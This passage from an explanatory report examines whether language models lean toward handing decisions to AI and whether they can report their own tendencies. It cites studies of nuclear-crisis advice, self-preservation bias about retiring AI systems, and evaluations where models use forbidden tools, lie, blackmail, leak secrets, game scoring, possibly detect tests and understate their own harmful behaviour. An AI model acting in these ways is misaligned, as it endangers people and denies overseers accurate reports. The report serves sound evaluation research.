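Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ministry's question in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* by having people and models assign work. The 21 models and 800 US participants from an online panel each acted as a manager assigning a project to either a human or an AI worker. Each case stated which worker would be more accurate and by how much, up to 35 points. It also stated how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. Forty people judged each case, and each model answered it 40 times.

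In the basic version, with 200 participants, the researchers fitted the choices to this equation:

probability of choosing the human = σ(a + b × human's accuracy advantage + c × human's enjoyment).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing b by c gives an exchange rate: the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. For people it was 3.46, so if the AI worker was 10 points more accurate, the human's enjoyment of the project had to be about 35 points to tip the decision. Thirteen of the models differed significantly from people. Eight of them gave enjoyment less weight, with exchange rates of about 4 to 25, and five gave it more.

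A model can have a high exchange rate without leaning toward AI. A model that gives enjoyment little weight will choose the AI more often than people do when the AI is more accurate but the human would enjoy the project. It will also choose the human more often than people do when the human is more accurate but would dislike the project. Averaged over both kinds of case, its lean could be zero. A plain preference for one type of worker would instead affect the equation's constant, a, which sets the choice when accuracy is equal and enjoyment is neutral.

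The comparison with people also depended on how important the project was. When Collins and colleagues labelled projects as low, medium or high stakes, the exchange rate for a new group of 600 people rose from 2.96 to 4.03 to 6.11. The models reacted more strongly, with a median increase from low to high stakes of 18.1, compared with 3.2 for people. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, while at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five models always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. So if the AI would do a project better but the human would enjoy it, many models would lean toward the human at low stakes and toward the AI at high stakes.

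The participants were not professional managers, so their choices reflect ordinary opinion rather than expertise. The cases also included each worker's accuracy, which a ministry would have to estimate. Assigning one project is a smaller step than giving software ongoing authority to decide claims, so the study measures only part of what the ministry would want to know.

### Advice in simulated crises

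Research on escalation began with wargames. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented nations in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Rivera's team had no human players for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether people would have done the same.

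Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts by giving both a wargame between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put frontier models in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. All the models made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. Models that were losing sometimes became less aggressive, but they never offered even a symbolic concession. Because each model was reacting to an opponent's moves, an escalation rate measured in such a game partly reflects the opponent's behavior.

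Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a single recommendation. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, then put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both developed in China. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

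Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare these recommendation rates with, so the rates don't measure leans. But the two models' rates are 8% and 23%, so whatever the right rate is, at least one model misses it by about 7 points or more.

The same reasoning doesn't work when the country being advised changes. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when the advice was for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference a bias, because the right answer may differ between countries. Pakistan, for example, threatens early use of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers the researchers reviewed, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

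The results for the United States also show how much a measured tendency depends on which actions a study counts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier foreign-policy benchmark in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Jensen and colleagues, however, found the fewest nuclear recommendations for that country. The two benchmarks tested different models and different kinds of action, so both results can be correct. An American official who knew only one result would get a misleading impression of the models' advice.

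### Why one figure can mislead

Some of the variation in models' answers remains even when only the order of the options changes. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An official who asks once can't know whether she would get the same answer on another try.

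Wording can change the rate further. Adding two sentences, one saying the state's survival was at risk and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The language of the question can also affect how often a model recommends escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two invented countries and asked for the final move, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, though all nine answered when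 the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A rate measured in the game may therefore not apply to a model that would refuse the real request.

A fixed list of answers can also create part of the measured rate. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation. Similarly, a model asked about housing benefit might prefer to give the software only the straightforward claims, but a yes-or-no test would count that as full support for the handover or full opposition to it.

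An average can also hide very different patterns of advice. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people and models in simplified races to develop AI and reports that the models chose more extreme strategies and that people varied more. If a cautious minister and a bold one would normally get advice from different people, relying on a model instead could narrow the range of advice they receive without changing the average.

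The *system prompt*, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model before any user writes to it, can also alter the model's advice. A ministry that tells its model to "look for efficiencies" may get more recommendations to automate than the developer found in testing. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system in use separately, with its own instructions, documents and tools. An update can also make a measurement obsolete. Jensen and colleagues limit their results to the versions they tested, and Collins and colleagues found wide differences even between models from the same family.

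The effect of the user's evident wishes is harder to separate from a lean, because models tend to agree with the people they advise. Jensen and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of a local official's opinion in their arms-control scenarios because every version included it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a better test, which asks whether a company should retire an AI system. Some versions ask whether to make the switch, and others ask "Should we fight to retain it?" Another set of versions varies whether the system facing retirement is the model itself or an unrelated system.

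The ministry could borrow the idea of asking in both directions. Suppose its model answers yes to "Should we hand this over?" in 80 of 100 cases, and yes to "Should we keep our caseworkers?" in 60 of the same cases. The model then supports the handover in 80 cases under the first wording and 40 under the second, an average of 60. Against a reference rate of 50%, it leans toward the handover by 10 points, not the 30 that the first question alone would suggest. The other 20 points probably come from the model's tendency to agree.

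Some rates are more stable. Trabelsi and colleagues used five phrasings of each question about investments, study, careers and start-ups, and the share of lists that included AI stayed between 72% and 77% when any one phrasing was left out. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, detailed descriptions of a company only modestly reduced the bias in strategic advice. Testers have to check how stable a lean is, because some will persist under almost any rewording.

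### What a measurement has to state

To interpret a lean, the ministry needs to know how the tester obtained it. The examples below are invented for the housing-benefit model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The recommendation counted | Giving software the first decision on claims; refusals and partial handovers counted separately |
| The cases and how the tester chose them | 100 proposed handovers, drawn at random from similar benefit offices |
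| The reference point | Trials in which caseworkers and software decided the same claims |
| Both rates and the lean | 80% against 50%, a lean of +30 points |
| Mistakes in each direction | 32 wrong recommendations to hand over, 2 to keep the caseworkers |
| The model and its setup | Exact version, system prompt, settings, language and test date |
| The effect of wording and repetition | Between 74% and 85% across five neutral wordings, each asked five times |
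| The effect of the user's wishes | 88% if the official favours the handover, 63% if she opposes it |

The lean also needs a margin of error. With 32 mistakes in one direction and 2 in the other across 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 40 points. Testing 400 different cases would halve the interval's width if mistakes occurred at the same rates, but asking about the same 100 cases four times would not, because repeated answers to one case tend to be similar. Jensen and colleagues therefore use the scenario as the unit of analysis, treating their 380,000 responses as evidence from 151 scenarios.

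## What language models say when asked about their own tendencies

Instead of running the hundred test cases, the ministry could ask its model how often it recommends giving this kind of work to AI. That would take seconds and cost almost nothing. If such answers were accurate, disclosure would be easy, because every model's advice could begin with a statement of its own tendency.

### Three kinds of self-report

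An official can ask a model about itself in at least three ways, and a different fact decides whether each answer is right.

| What the official asks | What the answer has to match |
|---|---|
| "Why did you recommend the handover here?" | Whatever in the model's processing produced this answer |
| "What would you recommend if a contractor did the work?" | The model's answer to that one prompt |
| "How often do you recommend the handover in cases like mine?" | The model's recommendation rate across many cases |

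A model's explanation of one answer can't reveal a lean, even if the explanation is true. The housing-benefit model could have supported each of its wrong recommendations with correct statements about cost and speed. Explanations can also be untrue. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. The reasoning that many models write out before answering can also omit what drove the answer. For example, a model might write only about cost and speed, even though it would have reversed its recommendation if the AI system had been a contractor.

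When a model predicts its answer to a single prompt, an official can easily check the prediction by giving the model that prompt, so she rarely needs it. To disclose a tendency, a model has to report how often the tendency appears across many cases. She can't easily check that report, because she would have to run all the cases herself.

### Comparing self-reports with measured behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own rates. They used nine evaluations:

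- discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- picking a wrong answer that earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- passing that customer to a human colleague
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged scenarios

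The twelve models came from six companies. Six of the models were small or mid-sized. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because it was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation has several *conditions*, and the researchers measured how often the model showed a particular behavior in each. In the test with objecting users, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. The researchers also asked the model to predict its rate for each subject.

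Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship to it. Suppose a model recommends the handover in 95% of cases about routine renewals, 85% about new claims, 75% about disputed claims and 65% about suspected fraud. Predictions of 35%, 25%, 15% and 5% would score +1, although each is 60 points too low. Predicting 80% for every kind of case would get the average right but score 0. Correlation measures only the pattern, and the ministry would want a disclosure to cover the level too. Blandfort and Pawar measured errors in the level separately.

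The table shows the average correlations. For the first column, the models had only a description of the situation. For the second, they saw the exact test items and predicted a rate for each.

| Who answers, and about whom | Description only | Exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

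When the models were given only a description, their statements about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Some models gave the same answer for every condition. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every exam subject.

Seeing the exact items improved the models' predictions, but the typical prediction still reached only 27% of its *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation possible given the random error in the measured rates. The items also gave the models more information than a ministry usually could. If the ministry had a hundred representative cases, it could ask the model for recommendations on them and count the results.

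### Whether the answers are about the model itself

A correlation of +0.24 could come from a little self-knowledge or a fair idea of how AI systems usually behave. To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar kept the test items the same and changed whom the question was about. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about the model itself. The difference was 0.03 in favour of the general question (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10).

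The average of other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of +0.35. That comparison slightly favours the other models, because averaging cancels out some of the random error. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the models had been describing their own particular tendencies, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

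Self-reports could also look poor because models all behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to report. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

individual share = 1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share specific to the model would be 56%. The estimated share was about 4% for exam accuracy, since the same subjects are hard for different models, but about 97% on the airline tests. It was also large for discrimination. Self-reports did no better where this share was large. With only a description, they scored −0.11 on discrimination, +0.01 on breaking the airline's rules and +0.08 on passing customers to a human.

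The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's rates far better than any form of asking, with a correlation of +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether a model's own answers added anything to that average. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Predictions that a model made after reading the exact test items added a little, with a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for the average. Most of this improvement came from the tests of discrimination and of objecting users. It may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could also pick up something the average misses by reading the items carefully.

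The models might have known their rates but avoided admitting them. Survey researchers handle embarrassing questions by asking people only how many statements on a list apply to them, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00. Deniability therefore didn't bring out hidden knowledge, although Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

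Asking models to compare two situations worked better than asking for a rate, scoring +0.22 when the models had only a description. A model that denies ever using a forbidden tool may still identify the situation in which it is more likely to use one. An official could therefore learn more by asking "Are you more likely to recommend automation for renewals or for disputed claims?" than by asking for a percentage, though she wouldn't learn how strongly the model leans toward automation in either case.

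Measuring behaviour is also difficult. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write substitute scenarios from the descriptions and measured behaviour in those scenarios. The results correlated with behaviour in the real test at only +0.14 on average. This should concern developers as well as anyone who relies on self-reports, because test cases that merely sound like the ministry's may be weak evidence of how the model will advise the ministry.

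### Answers that flatter the model

When models were asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general, their answers changed mainly by becoming more favourable. Across the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself, and predictions from the exact items were 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the same change of wording raised the predictions, so the models weren't simply giving lower numbers about themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. They had correctly predicted beforehand that models would understate harmful behaviour.

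The understatement was often larger when the researchers compared the models' predictions with what the models did. Direct self-reports underestimated harmful behaviour by 19 points on average, and by 42 points in the test with forbidden tools. A model's statement such as "I would not do that" is therefore weak reassurance.

A flattering self-report about delegation could err in either direction. A model trained to support human oversight might understate how often it recommends handing decisions to AI, while one trained to present itself as modern and efficient might overstate it. An official who knew only that self-reports tend to be flattering couldn't tell whether to adjust the answer up or down.

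When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking about AI agents in general or using measurements from a similar model. How well either substitute would work for delegation depends on how much models have in common. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for other jobs, so a general answer might get the direction of that bias right. But models differed widely in how they assigned projects to human and AI workers, and a general answer would miss those differences.

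### Larger models and the limits of the study

The frontier models in the study were not clearly better at describing their own tendencies than the smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When given the exact items, they scored +0.36, against +0.32 for the smaller models. These results don't rule out a modest improvement, but the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so any improvement seems to be in predicting AI systems generally.

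Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to direct self-reports. It improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three frontier models, but answers about AI agents in general improved too. Reasoning also changed how the models behaved, so the rate a model should report can depend on whether reasoning is on, which the user may not see.

Each correlation for a single model and evaluation comes from between 7 and 33 conditions, so the averages are much more reliable than the individual figures. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no variation to predict. These models may be that safe, or they may have detected that they were being tested. On the longer tasks, models given the "exact items" saw only the opening situation and had to predict how a long exchange would develop. Three of the planned results failed to replicate as specified on the final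 test data. The researchers used only low reasoning settings. They also used public evaluations, which may have appeared in the models' training data, but this should have made accurate predictions easier.

The study's most important limit for the ministry is that none of its nine evaluations measured a lean toward delegation. The airline test that counted transfers to a human comes closest, but it concerns giving work back to people. When the models saw the opening situation, their predictions about themselves scored +0.22, against +0.02 for the question about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves scored +0.21, so the +0.22 may not reflect self-knowledge. With only seven conditions per model, these figures can't support a firm conclusion.

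### Trust in algorithms, stated and acted on

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, by Bo, Mok and Anderson, provides more direct evidence on delegation. It compares models' stated trust in algorithms with the bets the models placed. In mid-2024, the researchers asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. Each model rated each task 100 times. All eight gave the human higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

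The same models then took the betting test, in which they saw both track records before betting $100 on the human or the algorithm. This test used six of the 27 tasks. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials. A model that always bet on the better predictor would therefore have chosen the algorithm half the time, but the models chose it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When both predictors were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

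The researchers fitted a statistical model to the bets and repeated the experiment with six newer models in January 2026. The figures below are their results converted into probabilities for a typical task. The lean is half the difference between the two middle columns, because each situation made up half the trials.

| Models | Backed the human when the human was better | Backed the algorithm when the algorithm was better | Lean toward the algorithm |
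|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% | +23 points |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% | +14 points |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% | +2 points |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% | +2 points |

An official who asked most of the 2024 models for their view would have concluded that they favoured human experts, but their choices leaned toward algorithms. Such a self-report would have been worse than none, because she might have adjusted the advice in favour of the algorithm and so added to the bias.

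By 2026, the newer models usually backed the better predictor, and their remaining lean toward algorithms just missed statistical significance. Their average trust ratings for humans and algorithms were close to equal, but all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. Overall, they now stated a stronger preference for algorithms than their bets showed. The gap between what models said and what they chose had reversed in about 18 months, so officials can't rely on a fixed rule for correcting what models say.

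The comparison has some weaknesses. The models had no information about accuracy when they gave their ratings, but they had both track records when they placed their bets. Someone could trust cardiologists more in general and still sensibly bet on an algorithm with a better record. But that doesn't explain why the smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm most of the time even when its record was worse. The models also rated their trust in someone else rather than predicting their own choices, so the ratings are only an indirect self-report. Finally, betting on one prediction, like assigning one project, delegates only a small decision.

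Wording affected the ratings too. The 2024 models rated an "LLM agent" lower than a plain "algorithm", and an "expert algorithm" higher. A ministry could get a different answer if it asked about "AI" than if it named the product it planned to buy.

### Evidence that models can report on themselves

Other experiments show that models' statements about themselves sometimes do depend on their internal activity. Lindsey tested this with *concept injection*, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and check whether the model reports the change. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that represented dust, and added this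 pattern to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. Neither it nor the other publicly released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result.

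Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just being more likely to produce a certain word. Concept injection gives good evidence for the first three, but Lindsey says he couldn't demonstrate the fourth directly.

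The ability was unreliable even in the best conditions. One model injected with the concept "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models have more of this ability than they show by default.

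Lindsey also tested how a model explains a single answer. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response as if the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's explanation therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and changing that state could make the explanation false.

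Asking a model to rate its own state can also change its activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight fairly small models to rate states such as interest and focus from 0 to 9 during conversations, and also estimated each state from the model's activations. The ratings were only weakly related to estimates from just before the question, and more strongly related to estimates from just after it. The question had changed the activations substantially, and a question about the length of the previous response changed them just as much. Altering the activations shifted the ratings, so the ratings weren't arbitrary, but they were poor measurements of the models' states before the question.

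*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) treats whether models can introspect as an open question. When models appear to introspect, they could be imitating the introspection in their training text, or inferring the answer from clues that an outside observer would also have. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with other models addresses the second possibility for rates of behaviour, and Lindsey's injections address it for momentary states.

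### Models that describe habits they learned in training

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues gave models extra training in a particular habit, without mentioning the habit or training the models to describe themselves. The models could then describe the habit. For example, a model that had learned to take gambles could report that it preferred risk to safety.

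Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this with open models, training only a very small number of parameters in a single layer. The table shows how many answers they classed as self-aware.

| Habit learned in training | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles over safe rewards | 100% |
| Writing insecure computer code | 85% |
| Steering a user into saying "ring" | 66% |
| Steering a user into saying "spring" | 56% |

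These results seem to conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, but the habits tested were unusual. Researchers had deliberately trained each one into the model, whereas most ordinary tendencies are by-products that vary from case to case. The questions were also easier. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model can correctly answer "risk" without knowing whether it gambles in 60% of cases or 95%.

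Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed pattern to the activations of a model that had not been trained into the habit made it describe the habit about as often as a trained model did. The pattern for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, and neither worked well for the other habit. The models therefore seem to have learned separate self-descriptions rather than a general ability to observe themselves. A model that accurately describes its tendency to take risks may still give no useful information about delegation.

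The pattern may also work by making the word "risk" more likely, whether the model is choosing a gamble or describing itself. That would fall short of Lindsey's fourth requirement, though an official who only wants a correct answer might not mind. Asking a model outright could well reveal that its developer had trained it heavily to favour automation, but is less likely to reveal a moderate lean that nobody intended.

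### Why a model can report a state but not a rate

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that fits both sets of results. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain what it is about to say, so it could learn to report that. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models can learn to predict features of their own answers better than other models trained on the same data can. A rate across many prompts emerges only when the model answers them and someone counts the results, so it isn't present in the activations in the same way.

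People have the same difficulty. A caseworker may know why she is hesitating over a particular claim but not realize, until she checks her records, that she approves more claims in the morning than in the afternoon.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the language model scores each case on how well it suits automation and recommends the handover if the score is above 40. The ministry's case scores 55. If the model could read this score accurately, it could explain why it recommended the handover and predict that it would still do so if some detail lowered the score by 10. But how often it recommends a handover depends on how many other cases score above 40, and those cases aren't in the conversation.

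Suppose that training has added 10 to every score. The addition is present in every case, so the model might be able to detect it, much as the models in the risk experiment could describe their habit. How much it raises the rate would still depend on the scores in the other cases. The rate would rise from 50% to 80% if 30 of the hundred cases would otherwise have scored between 30 and 40, but only to 53% if three would have. If the lean comes from many small associations in the training text, there may be no single addition to detect.

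Even with an accurate figure for its own rate, a model couldn't work out its lean by introspection alone. It would also need the reference rate, which is a fact about benefit offices.

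## Training a model to report its tendencies, or showing it its record

Ordinary training may never teach a language model to describe itself, because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no part of it rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. A developer could teach this by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further) on examples of its own behaviour. The developer could instead train the model to be candid, or let it quote its test results rather than rely on self-knowledge.

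### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues asked models short questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number or pick the option that made more money. They then gave the models the prompt itself and compared the responses with the predictions. Before any extra training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

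GPT-4o could have improved just by learning patterns that anyone could find in the examples. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same records. Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. More examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

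The researchers also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions about itself would change too. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about the model itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

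Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that comparing two models can mislead. Models with different training data, or different ways of generalising from it, may predict each other badly even if neither has special access to itself. The experiment with changed behaviour is less open to this objection because it involves one model, but nearly two-thirds of that model's predictions were wrong.

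The limits that Binder and colleagues found matter more to the ministry. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a doubtful user 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage over another model on the tendency most like a lean. Models also couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. The researchers suggest that a model predicts a feature by working out its answer internally and then reading the feature off, which it can do for one word but not for a page. The recommendation at the end of a three-page memo on benefit claims is a feature of a long answer, so a model may be unable to predict it.

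### Teaching a model its own rates

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to report rates across many cases. They chose the tendency to say yes, which differs a good deal between models. Their test questions covered 151 kinds of behaviour, and for each kind, "yes" endorsed the behaviour in some questions and "no" endorsed it in others. The gap between the two endorsement rates shows how much a model favours "yes". The housing-benefit model that supported the handover in 80 cases under one wording and 40 under the opposite wording has a gap of 40 points.

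In each training example, the model was given a few questions of one kind and had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The right answer was its own measured rate. The researchers then tested the models on 40 kinds of behaviour left out of training. The table shows how well the predicted gaps correlated with the measured ones.

| Model | Before training | After training, compared with its new behaviour | After training, compared with its old behaviour | How far training moved the gap |
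|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at describing this tendency, so developers can train some self-description into a model. But the last column shows a side effect. Because the same weights produce a model's answers and its statements about them, training that changes the statements can also change the answers. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a newly trained model may partly describe the model it used to be. Qwen's results fit this warning, since its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call Llama the clearest case because its behaviour changed most, but in their figures Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour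 better than its old. Correlation may understate the problem, though, because it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall.

In an invented example of this error, the housing-benefit model recommends the handover in 80% of cases, and the developer trains it to say so. The training also shifts the model's advice, and it now recommends the handover in 65% of cases. An official who is told "80%" and knows that 50% would be right corrects for a lean of 30 percentage points, when the lean is only 15. The developer measures again, goes back to the original model and trains it to say 65%.

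| Round | Rate the model learns to state | Actual rate after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 3 points |
| 3 | 62% | 61% | 1 point |

The error shrinks here because the example assumes that which number is taught has little effect on the advice. Without that assumption, the rounds might never converge, and Blandfort and Pawar's table covers only one round. Even if the rounds converge, the developer has to run the hundred cases after each one to find out, and by then it has the right figure and could print that instead.

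The developer could avoid the delay by training *on-policy*, which means continually recomputing the right answers from the model as it changes, so that no example describes an earlier version. Geiping argues that a model trained on out-of-date answers can learn only to infer the figure from clues in the question. His own on-policy training concerns facts that a computer can read off while the model processes a single word, such as which part of the network handled it. Keeping a recommendation rate current takes much more computation, because each update would require another run through the cases. He notes that Guo and colleagues (2026) have evaluated on-policy training for reports of behaviour, the kind of report the ministry needs.

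### Why the gains stay narrow

Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that training a model to report some tendencies helps it report others. After the training on yes-rates, all four models described their patterns of discrimination better, with Gemma's correlation rising by 0.41. But the training also made the models behave more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.12 for Gemma, leaving about 0.29 of its gain that could reflect self-knowledge. For the other three models, this remainder was between 0.07 and 0.14. The models' reports of their exam accuracy and of their tendency to give in to objecting users did not consistently improve.

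The researchers also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, in which a model learns to predict a feature of its answer to a single prompt. The table compares how this training affected those predictions with how it affected the models' descriptions of their own rates.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting one answer | Correlation between stated and measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
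| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

The models learned to predict their individual answers, in two cases very well, but remained almost as poor as before at reporting how they usually behave. A vendor's claim that a model accurately predicts its own answers therefore doesn't show whether the model can disclose its systematic tendencies.

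Blandfort and Pawar tentatively extend their explanation of weak self-reports to these results. If no single case contains the rate, fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate a type of case with a memorised number. A model that had memorised its rate for housing benefit would then be unable to report its rate for parking fines, unless the developer measured that rate too and trained the model on it.

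### Accurate reports without training in reporting

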